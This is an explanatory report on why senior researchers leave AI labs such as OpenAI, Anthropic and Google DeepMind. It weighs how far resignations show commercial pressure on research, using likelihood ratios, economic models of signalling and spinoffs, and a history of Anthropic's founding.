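# Departures of technical leaders from AI labs, and what they show about commercial pressure on research

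## How AI labs came to combine research with products

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, whose researchers develop general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are companies in their own right, while Google DeepMind and Meta's research groups belong to much larger businesses. Since 2020, senior researchers have repeatedly left such labs soon after a change of product or strategy. Many observers take these departures as a sign of commercial pressure, meaning that revenue, competition and investors influence what a lab's researchers work on, publish and release. In their view, labs increasingly favour research that makes money over research that is open to outsiders or concerned with safety.

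The departures that people interpret as signs of commercial pressure on research are mostly those of technical leaders: chief scientists, research heads, technical co-founders, team leads, and researchers known for a major result. Labs employ many other researchers and staff, whose departures rarely make the news.

### Why a few people matter so much

Building a large model starts with pretraining, a long computation in which the model learns to predict text or other data from an enormous collection of examples. Developers must first choose the model's size, the proportions of different data and the training method. Researchers call these choices a recipe, and a bad one is expensive. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, put the computing cost of one full experiment at tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than a hundred million. Much of a recipe is never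 published and stays with the people who saw earlier runs fail.

Few people have had the chance to learn large-scale pretraining, because only a handful of companies own enough chips. One headhunter in the same article estimated that about 200 people in all of China could lead such an effort. Headhunters profit from scarcity, so the estimate may be too low, but a recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a 2024 target list of only a few hundred names. With so few candidates, a single hire can matter. According to 华尔街见闻, one researcher who had run pretraining on images and text at Alibaba quickly made an advance at ByteDance that became the basis of its video generator, Seedance.

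A departure can hurt a company without hurting the field. When people change jobs, their methods spread and rivals catch up. This can happen even with methods the company never published.

Technical leaders also take colleagues with them. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, counts 14 other researchers who eventually followed Dario Amodei from OpenAI to Anthropic. The labs were small enough for losing a group that size to hurt them. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had 300 employees in 2023, up from 85 at the start of that year, and OpenAI had 770. A group of fifteen would have been 5% of Anthropic's staff.

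A respected research head can also help a lab recruit, because people who could work at any lab have reason to care who their colleagues will be. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the shortage of such people also gives them leverage over executives. Investors have an interest in particular people too. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it listed the reputation of its chief executive, Amodei, among the risks to the business, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

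### From academic freedom to the need for revenue

In the 2010s companies found much of this expertise in universities. In December 2013 Facebook chose Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, to run its new AI lab. Uber hired so heavily from Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab in 2015 that Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) described the lab as cleaned out. By then more than half of new PhDs in AI were going into industry. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the hiring of top faculty a tragedy of the commons, because a professor who left for one company would no longer train experts for all of them to hire.

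Besides money, the labs offered researchers freedom and time. Facebook AI Research, the lab that LeCun set up, promised its scientists "the freedom to control their own agenda" (2018), published its work openly and let many of them split their time between the company and a university. DeepMind built whole teams around single scientific problems and gave them years to work. Open publication suited academics, whose careers depend on it, and the companies probably risked little by allowing it, since not much revenue yet depended on any one paper.

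OpenAI started even further from commerce, as a non-profit set up to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Less than four years later, in July 2019, it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contrasts this deal with the founding aim.

Labs had to spend much more on compute, the computing capacity used to train, run and study models. The compute behind the most advanced models doubled about every six months for 15 years, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). That is a sixteenfold rise every two years. Chips become roughly twice as efficient over the same two years, so spending has to rise about eightfold to keep up, or nearly triple every year.

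Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models, including hardware, energy and staff, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the cost multiplies about 1,100 times in eight years. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them.

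Labs kept paying for more compute because it kept producing better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that researchers could describe this improvement with "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it.

Donations could hardly keep up with such growth. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It created a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and to provide that return the company needed to sell something.

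Anthropic chose another legal form, the public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives a board room to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not reduce what the company must spend on chips. Researchers at Google and Meta had a rich parent company to pay for chips, but they had to share them with its other businesses.

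### Five routes from a commercial decision to a researcher

Commercial decisions usually affect research by changing scientists' working conditions, so executives rarely need to tell a scientist to stop doing science. These changes commonly take five forms.

Commercial pressure affects research most plainly when a company moves compute from research to products. In March 2025 OpenAI launched an image generator and could not meet demand for it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later recalled the decision "to take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment", and described it as sacrificing the future for the present (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*). A lab cannot quickly buy enough chips to avoid this choice, because even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets wait months or years for large orders.

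AI labs do not always give customers priority for compute, though. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on computing capacity, a policy that can reduce Google Cloud's sales in the short run. According to Downing's (2026) *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. By the company's own estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. Both examples are evidence against the simple view that products deprive research of compute. But "research and development" can include training the next model for sale, so a lab could spend heavily on it while scientists doing unprofitable research still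 wait for chips.

A company can also tighten publication review. Meta required its Fundamental AI Research lab, which had promised open publication in 2018, to put its papers through an additional check before release. Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that several members saw this as limiting a freedom they had previously had. A publication embargo, which delays the release of a finished paper, is stricter. Under either rule, the research may continue as before, but outsiders learn of it late or never, and its author goes without the credit.

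By July 2026 Google DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its leaders a Nobel Prize. DeepMind moved staff to projects built around Gemini, Google's large language model, and to work on enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.

Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, linked the closure of the AlphaFold team to the company's focus on Gemini. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, pointed out that AlphaFold had largely done what it was built to do, and that scientists elsewhere were already carrying the work forward. Both accounts can be true. An outsider cannot tell from the closure alone whether a team was closed for commercial reasons or because it had finished its work.

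Competition over release dates can leave less time for testing. In December 2025, OpenAI released a new image model during a "code red", an internal emergency that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared after Google's Gemini 3 drew wide attention. *OpenAI releases new image model* (Goldman, 2025) describes the launch as a race against Google's rival image tool. When a lab times a release to answer a competitor's, its testers have to fit their work into the days that remain, and a problem they find late is harder to act on. The image launch is an example of this pressure, but it is not evidence that OpenAI cut a test short.

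Finally, a company can drop a line of work from its plans. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, said in July 2026 that DeepMind had changed its strategy of nine years, which was to pick large scientific challenges and give each project one clear goal. It now concentrates on Gemini-powered systems that assist scientists and automate parts of their research. Such a change can happen without anyone losing their job, but a researcher who wants to work on another problem like protein folding may find no project for it.

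### Open research, open weights and safety research

Complaints about commercial pressure often run together three activities that a lab can expand or cut separately.

Open research means publishing methods and results so that outsiders can use and check them. People argue for it partly to limit the power of a few companies or countries. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* calls for shared data, models and computing so that knowledge is not concentrated in their hands.

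Releasing a model with open weights means letting anyone download its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and run it. A company can do this without disclosing its training data or methods, which leaves outsiders able to use the model but not reproduce it. A company can also publish a detailed paper about a model without letting outsiders run it.

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on finding and limiting the harm they could do. Labs may publish it or keep it secret, and it can also help their business, since customers dislike unreliable products.

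A lab's openness, the compute it leaves for research and its safety research are only loosely connected, as OpenAI's spring of 2025 illustrates. While its image generator was pulling compute away from research, the company announced plans for its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019, one that users could run on their own hardware, as reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT image tool is "melting" GPUs*. The planned release suggested that OpenAI was becoming more open, even as the loss of compute suggested that its research was declining. Neither is much evidence about the state of its safety research.

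Secrecy is even harder to interpret, because there are two respectable-sounding reasons for it. Withholding a method or a model keeps it both from competitors and from people who would misuse it. Anthropic warned investors in its filing about customers using models for malware and phishing.

Some employees make the safety argument too, not just executives. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report that in November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' most capable internal models were too dangerous to release. Those employees were arguing for less openness, at the expense of revenue. So a drop in publications or releases does not by itself show that commercial interests have prevailed, and a researcher who resigns over safety may want the lab to share less.

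### What the departures might reveal

A technical leader's departure may reflect a change in these priorities, for example if the company has taken away compute or blocked a paper. But the same person may leave for better pay, to start a company, after a quarrel, or because a project has ended. A change of strategy shortly before a departure fits the first explanation, but AI labs change strategy so often that almost any resignation will follow one.

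A list of departures also leaves out the people who join. Labs were still drawing professors and students out of universities in September 2026, a trend that worried Frazier (2026) in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. Even an accurate headcount would be an imperfect measure of the work. Anthropic told investors that its own models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, so a team can now shrink while its output grows.

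## When a resignation counts as evidence

Some writers treat the departures as one pattern with a single cause. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the job moves of about 60 leading figures among some 40 organisations. It argues that OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman, exposed a conflict between fast commercialisation and a more cautious approach to capability and safety research. The people who left afterwards were mostly on the cautious side. Fletcher and Khan argue that safety-minded researchers go to Anthropic or to new companies, while commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return to it.

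Fletcher and Khan have better evidence of motive for some people than for others. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than humans, said publicly that safety had fallen behind products. They cite no such statement from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, or Lilian Weng, a vice-president of research and safety. Instead, they infer a motive from the side they associate each person with.

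The returns are harder to fit into the pattern. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with several people who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2026 three of them, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan suggest that the new company may have met obstacles, that OpenAI may have made a better offer, or that OpenAI's resources suited their work. If someone counts as commercially minded because they returned, no return could contradict the pattern. Testing it would require knowing each person's outlook before the move.

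### How far one exit should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

When a technical leader resigns without explanation, it is weak evidence that commercial priorities are driving leaders out of the lab, because leaders so often leave for other reasons. In a hypothetical case, a leader has an 18% chance of leaving in a given year if that claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. If the claim starts at even odds, or 50%, one unexplained resignation moves the odds to 18 to 15, which is a probability of 18/33, or about 55%.

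Now suppose the leader publishes a specific criticism and gives up something valuable to do so. Say the chance of this in a given year is 8% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. Because the resignation is four times as likely if the claim is true, a reader who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true would move to 80%, and a sceptic who started at 20% would move to 50%. Two readers can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the lab.

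In real cases the ratio is a judgement. The second number is usually the harder one to estimate, since it is how often someone would leave in just this way if commercial pressure had nothing to do with it.

### Colleagues who leave together

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Fletcher and Khan name eight people who left OpenAI around the turn of 2021 and founded Anthropic. If all eight had decided separately, and each exit had a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 4⁸, or 65,536, which would be nearly conclusive.

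But these colleagues knew the same disputes and could talk to one another before deciding. Once a few had committed to a new company, the others had a job waiting there with people they trusted. Some might have left without fully sharing the complaint. If the eight exits were one decision, the ratio is still 4 and the probability still 80%. The right figure lies between these extremes, probably much nearer the lower one.

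Someone who resigns with a group and signs its joint statement can still add evidence by describing a meeting or decision that the others did not witness. Two people who leave a year apart for different employers and give the same specific reason may add more evidence than eight who sign one statement.

### Launches and ordinary turnover

An exit soon after a product launch can be a coincidence, though the timing makes many exits look meaningful. A lab that launches 12 products a year on random dates averages 12 × 30/365, or about 0.99, launches in any 30 days. The chance that at least one launch fell in the 30 days before a given exit is 1 − exp(−12 × 30/365), or about 63%. So most exits would follow a launch within a month even if launches never influenced anyone's decision.

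This also limits what timing can show. At best, commercial pressure would make every exit follow a launch within the chosen period. The likelihood ratio would then be 1/0.63, or about 1.6. A longer period makes the coincidence even less informative:

| Days before the exit | Chance of at least one launch | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 4.9 |
| 30 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 90 | 95% | 1.05 |

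A short period helps only if the observer chooses it, and says which events count, before looking at the dates. If counting reorganisations and funding rounds as well brings the total to 24 events a year, the 30-day figure rises from 63% to 86%.

Real launches tend to cluster, which lowers these percentages somewhat, but leaders may also put off leaving until they have finished a product, so an exit could follow a launch without any quarrel. A departure soon after a rare event is stronger evidence of a connection. If a board dismisses its chief executive once in ten years, the chance that this happened in the 30 days before a given exit is under 1%. An exit that soon after a dismissal is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the leader may have left because of the power struggle itself and not its effect on research.

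The number of exits also needs to be compared with normal turnover. A lab with 40 technical leaders and a yearly turnover of 15% will lose six of them in an average year with no change of strategy. If they leave independently, it will lose between four and eight in about three years out of four, and ten or more in about one year out of fifteen. Among five such labs, the chance that at least one loses ten or more in a given year is about 29%. A reporter could accurately describe the departures from that lab and still be wrong to look for a shared cause.

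The true rate at which technical leaders leave AI labs is uncertain. According to Fletcher and Khan, Thinking Machines' founders stayed at OpenAI for an average of three to four years, and Anthropic's founders for two to four. If every leader had the same constant chance of leaving, an average stay of 3.5 years would mean that about 29% left each year, or eleven of the 40.

That is probably too high, because these averages cover only people who left. They also come from OpenAI, which was about five years old when Anthropic's founders resigned, so none of them could have stayed for ten years. Yann LeCun, by contrast, spent 12 years at Meta.

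### The cost of speaking out

A silent exit and a public accusation require different sacrifices from the person leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty makes members less likely to leave and more likely to use voice.

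Hirschman later wrote that, in the book, he had considered exit "generally costless" unless loyalty was present, and had thought voice took time and effort. This fits AI labs quite well. A leader with offers from several rivals may even profit from leaving, so outsiders learn little from the exit alone. They would learn more from months of argument inside the company, but they seldom see it. Exit also weakens voice, because fewer people remain to object once the most dissatisfied have gone. A lack of objections therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining staff are content.

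Hirschman also came to think he had exaggerated the burden of voice. The 1970 protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people sometimes want to speak out. A researcher who denounces an unpopular company may enjoy the approval, so a public statement is not necessarily a sacrifice.

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when a sacrifice makes a message believable. In his model, employers can observe schooling but not ability. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain diploma and 1 to everyone else. Earning the diploma takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in wages for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. Since the diploma raises the wage by 1, it is worth the effort only for the able worker, so it reveals ability even if the course taught nothing.

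Giving up valuable shares is convincing evidence that a departing leader is sincere if nobody would do it without believing the complaint. It is less convincing when a rival replaces the shares, or when the leader starts a company that will attract investors by promising to be safer, because these gains reduce the overall loss. Contracts that forbid former staff to criticise the company discourage them from speaking, so someone who leaves silently under one may be as unhappy as someone who speaks.

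Even a large sacrifice shows only that the person leaving believes their own complaint. Sincere people can misjudge a risk or know only one team's side of a dispute.

### Lost freedom and rejected ideas

Some researchers leave without accusing anyone because the job has become worth less to them. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) asked whether scientists accept lower wages in return for the freedom to do science. The ablest scientists can get both high pay and freedom, so Stern compared different job offers to the same person rather than salaries across scientists. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 biologists finishing their first postdoc (Williams 2015, *Scientific workforce*, MIT lecture slides). The survey covered whether each employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue earlier research.

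Among competing job offers, those with more scientific freedom paid less, even when only jobs outside universities were counted. In a simple comparison between people, more freedom went with higher pay, as one would expect if ability raised both. The sample is small, and the result depends on the competing offers being equally serious and on freedom not coming with other, unmeasured advantages. Scientists may also want to publish because it leads to better-paid work later.

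If AI researchers feel the same way, a lab that restricts publication makes the job worth less to them, and some will leave even though their salaries have not changed. Commercial pressure would have caused these departures, yet from outside they might look like ordinary moves to a better job. Pay and research freedom are partly substitutes, so a raise could prevent such departures, and "she left for money" and "she left because of the publication rules" can both be true of one person.

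Researchers differ widely in how much they mind limits on publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without extra pay. Those who published mainly to advance knowledge wanted more compensation than those who published mainly to help their careers, and more able scientists also wanted more. A publication rule could therefore drive out a few of a lab's best and most idealistic people while hardly bothering most of their colleagues. AI researchers, who are often paid far more than young biologists, may want a different amount.

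Companies may also have good reasons to take control. Williams describes a 2008 model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which a university lets scientists choose their approach and a company directs them towards the most profitable one. The company has to pay scientists extra to accept this direction. If a scientist would do freely chosen work for 100, would want 40 more for unwelcome work, and expects unwelcome work half the time, the company must offer 120. The extra pay is worthwhile when a line of research is close to a valuable product, and the more valuable the product, the earlier the company benefits from taking control. Some scientists will then prefer to go elsewhere. On this model, one should expect tighter direction and some departures when research becomes lucrative, even if the character of a lab's managers has not changed.

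Leaders also leave because the company has turned down their ideas. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) examined case histories of companies founded by former employees of others in the same industry, drawn from early car making, semiconductors and lasers. It found that many founders had quarrelled with their employers over technology or management. For example, a research manager at the laser maker Spectra-Physics wanted to miniaturise a laser for scanners. When the company declined, the manager left and helped found Uniphase, whose small lasers made hand-held scanners possible.

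Some technical leaders have left because they wanted their employer to be more commercial. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild Semiconductor and founded Intel in 1968, partly because Fairchild was failing to turn its new technology into products. A technical leader's disagreement with management therefore doesn't show that research was losing to revenue unless we know that the leader wanted to protect research.

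New companies of this kind were also more common around takeovers and, in semiconductors, at firms that hired a chief executive from outside. Successful firms produced more of them than weak ones did. These comparisons are useful for AI labs, which have had many disputes over control and have been very successful. The case histories are weaker evidence about motives, because they rest partly on the accounts of founders, who have reason to remember their old bosses as short-sighted.

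Klepper and Thompson turned the idea into a model. Let θ be the best strategy and x the one the company follows. The company's value is A − (θ − x)², where A is the most it could be worth. A manager who believes the best strategy is θᵢ thinks the company is wasting (θᵢ − x)², and leaves once this amount is at least k, the cost of starting a new company. If the manager puts the waste at 9 and a new company costs 10, the manager stays. If investors' eagerness lowers the cost to 8, the same manager leaves.

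Departures can increase when money for start-ups is plentiful, even if disagreements are no deeper than before. This is a serious rival explanation for departures during an investment boom, and it allows that the person leaving sincerely disagreed with the lab but did not find it worth acting on until the boom.

The model does not show who is right. Klepper and Thompson suppose that the dissenting manager is better informed and that colleagues fail to recognise it. Other models, including an earlier one of their own, assume that everyone is overconfident. The two situations look much the same from outside, because in both one person is sure of an idea and the others are not persuaded.

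The rejected idea does not have to be new, either. Thompson and Chen's *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* points to many founders who left to continue with old technology that their employers were abandoning. A researcher whose lab has dropped a line of work in favour of its main language model is in a similar situation. The new company's programme can be better evidence of the dispute than anything the founder says about it, because outsiders can compare the programme with what the old employer stopped doing.

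### Which departures the public hears about

The exits that outsiders hear about are a biased sample, because people who leave contented have little reason to write more than a polite farewell, and newspapers have little reason to print it. Suppose that six leaders leave a lab and one of them warns of danger. If the press is certain to report the warning and has a one-in-five chance of reporting each of the other exits, it will report two exits on average. Across many such labs, half of the reported exits would be warnings, compared with a sixth of all exits.

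People who stay are also evidence, though they are even harder to see. In the earlier example of a lab with 40 leaders, each leader has an 18% chance of leaving if commercial priorities are driving people out and a 15% chance if they are not. Six silent exits, counted alone and treated as independent, give a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to the sixth power, or about 3, which raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 75%. But each of the 34 who stayed had an 82% chance of staying if the claim is true and an 85% chance if it is false, a ratio slightly below 1. Including them lowers the combined ratio to 0.88 and the probability to 47%. Six exits from a lab of this size are very slight evidence against the claim, since we would expect a little over seven if it were true.

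Staying is also ambiguous. Some people stay because they approve of the lab, some because they hope to change it, and some because their shares have not vested yet.

Public attention can make a claim look better supported than it is. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread through repetition. People judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and repetition makes examples easier to recall. Those who know little about a subject reasonably copy others who seem to know more. Others repeat the belief to win approval or because doubting it would be awkward. Together, these processes form what the paper calls an availability cascade. Activists can set one off deliberately, which may be useful if it draws attention to a neglected problem.

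Lichtenberg applied the idea to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of the audience does not show whether Coxon was right. More senior people had issued similar warnings to much smaller audiences. By then the American public had turned against data centres, which may have made it more receptive to his warning.

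Insiders are less prone to this problem, because people with plenty of their own information don't need to copy anyone. But Kuran and Sunstein also describe local cascades, which stay within a small group such as a circle of activists. Safety researchers at rival labs often know one another, and a colleague may endorse a resignation letter out of friendship or shared conviction. The endorsement is stronger evidence if the colleague adds something they saw themselves.

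### Five checks

Five questions help to distinguish a resignation that counts as evidence from an ordinary one. The answers overlap, since someone who has documents will usually also have a specific complaint. A resignation that meets all five tests is therefore not five separate pieces of evidence.

1. Did the leaver give a specific reason? "The company cancelled my project in March and gave its chips to the product team" is a statement that others can confirm or deny. A remark about lost values fits almost any disappointment.

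2. What did it cost? Shares, salary and future job offers all count, less whatever the leaver gained by going. A high cost is evidence of sincerity.

3. Did people who stayed confirm it? They risk more than a former colleague does by contradicting their employer. The best confirmation comes from someone who saw the events and has no plans to join the leaver's next venture.

4. Are there documents or data? Internal messages, publication records and figures for computing capacity can show whether conditions changed, and when. They matter most when they date from before the quarrel, because neither side could then have written them to win it.

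5. Where did the leaver go? A move to a rival that pays more and publishes less is hard to reconcile with a complaint about secrecy. A researcher who takes a pay cut to continue the cancelled work at a university has made the complaint much easier to believe.

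## 2019 to 2022: the first splits at OpenAI and Google

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company to raise money. By the end of 2020, it was selling a product and had lost its vice-president of research. Many people have attributed the departure to the product. At Google in the same period, two researchers lost their jobs after a dispute over a critical paper, and two others left because Google would not launch their chatbot.

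### OpenAI's path from non-profit to product

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the full model was withheld because people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so that outsiders could study each before the next appeared, and published the full model after nine months. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people in a Cornell survey found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72).

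GPT-2 was an early case of OpenAI withholding a model, but it is a poor example of commercial pressure because OpenAI had no product to protect and eventually released the model. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all later left to found Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, so the principle of withholding a model was not what they came to dislike about OpenAI.

Money became a problem around the same time. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI was also paying more for computing than rivals that were owned by cloud companies and did not have to pay market rates.

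OpenAI's capped-profit company of March 2019 was supposed to bring in investors without giving them control. The first investors' returns were limited to 100 times their money. Anything above that belonged to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI said at the time that its daily work would not change and that it would develop "new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before working out how to earn a return. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

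When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI still rejected building a product. It said a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but that building one "would mean changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019). It planned instead to license some of its technology, mainly through Microsoft.

Eleven months later OpenAI launched a product that let customers' software send text to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and receive text back. Customers could apply for paid access. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model. The revenue would pay for research, safety and policy work, and few outsiders could afford to run such a large model themselves. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the model, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

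In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft called the licence exclusive, but InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted that OpenAI would keep offering everyone else access through its interface.

These announcements are better evidence of commercial pressure than any resignation. Within 15 months, OpenAI went from ruling out products until it had safe AGI to selling a product, and it named the need for money as a reason. The announcements are much weaker evidence that research suffered, because the revenue was meant to pay for research. The change in openness is harder to interpret because OpenAI had made the same argument about misuse for GPT-2, when it had nothing to sell, but withholding the new model also protected its income.

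### The founding of Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the lab's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. He and a few colleagues were planning a project that they told OpenAI would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI also put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, and praised her leadership of the GPT-3 launch.

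The colleagues included Tom Brown, the lead engineer of GPT-3; Sam McCandlish, a research lead; and Clark, the policy director. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that most of them left in December or January and that Anthropic registered in California on 3 February 2021. Paul Christiano, who led work on making language models follow human intentions, also left OpenAI early in 2021 but was not part of the group, so a simple count of exits would overstate the split. He left to do more theoretical research and founded a non-profit for it.

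The usual explanation for the split dates from the following May, when Anthropic announced its first $124 million of investment. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) covered the story for the Financial Times. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes the key sentence of the press coverage, in which two people familiar with the split said that it "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment. That wording does not specify whether the colleagues objected to the investment itself, its terms, or something that happened afterwards.

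In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said the real disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, and whether safety was more than something a company talks about to attract recruits. He rejected the usual explanation that his group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or objected to commercialisation, though he recalled a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. His team had built GPT-3, and he had helped to commercialise it.

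Amodei also said he had stopped arguing because trying to change someone else's vision was "incredibly unproductive", and it was better to leave with people you trust and build something that competitors would want to copy. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice and hoped that exit would be more persuasive.

The founders' other accounts differ more in tone than in substance. In 2022 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that the group had wanted to work together on one focused research bet, which was to make AI that people could steer, interpret and rely on. In June 2026 Dario Amodei was blunter, telling Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with people when you neither share their vision nor trust them, according to Business Today (2026).

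All of this testimony comes from people with a commercial interest. By 2024 Amodei ran a company that charged for its chatbot, Claude, so it would have been awkward for him to say that he had left OpenAI because he objected to its commercialization. Citing safety, however, was good for business. Anthropic's staff speak of presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and in 2026 it ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in its chatbot. Evidence from before Anthropic had customers is more useful.

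Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders for a March 2026 article, which To Vima republished. They report that in his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that distinguished two types of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, and Amodei counted OpenAI among these. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

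The memo supports part of each explanation. Amodei thought that OpenAI had become too much of a market company, which his 2024 denial leaves out. The denial was otherwise accurate, because he wanted a quarter of the ideal company to be commercial. He apparently also objected to the people who would decide how commercial OpenAI should be.

Amodei's quarrels with OpenAI's leaders began before the product existed. In 2017 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested selling AGI to governments, including those of Russia and China. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting. That year he also watched OpenAI dismiss 10% to 20% of its 60 employees after Musk asked for a list of what each had contributed. In early 2018 he agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Sam Altman accepted this, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also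 told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

OpenAI's leaders later fought over credit and over who could work on what. Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, and Daniela Amodei, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than let him. When Altman promoted Dario Amodei in 2019, he told the board that Dario would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed not to disparage projects he did not believe in. At a meeting a few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

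The terms Amodei set for staying at OpenAI are the best evidence of his motives. When Altman went to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei replied that he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Someone protesting against commercialisation might have asked for a limit on what Microsoft could license, or for a guaranteed share of computing for safety research. Amodei may have wanted control so that he could make such changes, but neither of his reported terms concerned OpenAI's commercial work.

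The five checks for judging a resignation give a mixed result here. The founders' public reasons were vague, and only the private memo was specific. They gave up senior posts at a leading lab, but they had $124 million within five months, which makes the sacrifice weaker evidence of their motives. People on both sides have confirmed a bitter conflict, though they mostly describe a struggle over power, credit and trust. The memo and Altman's email to the board were written at the time, which makes them more reliable than later interviews. The company the founders started fits a wish for more research and less product, at least at first.

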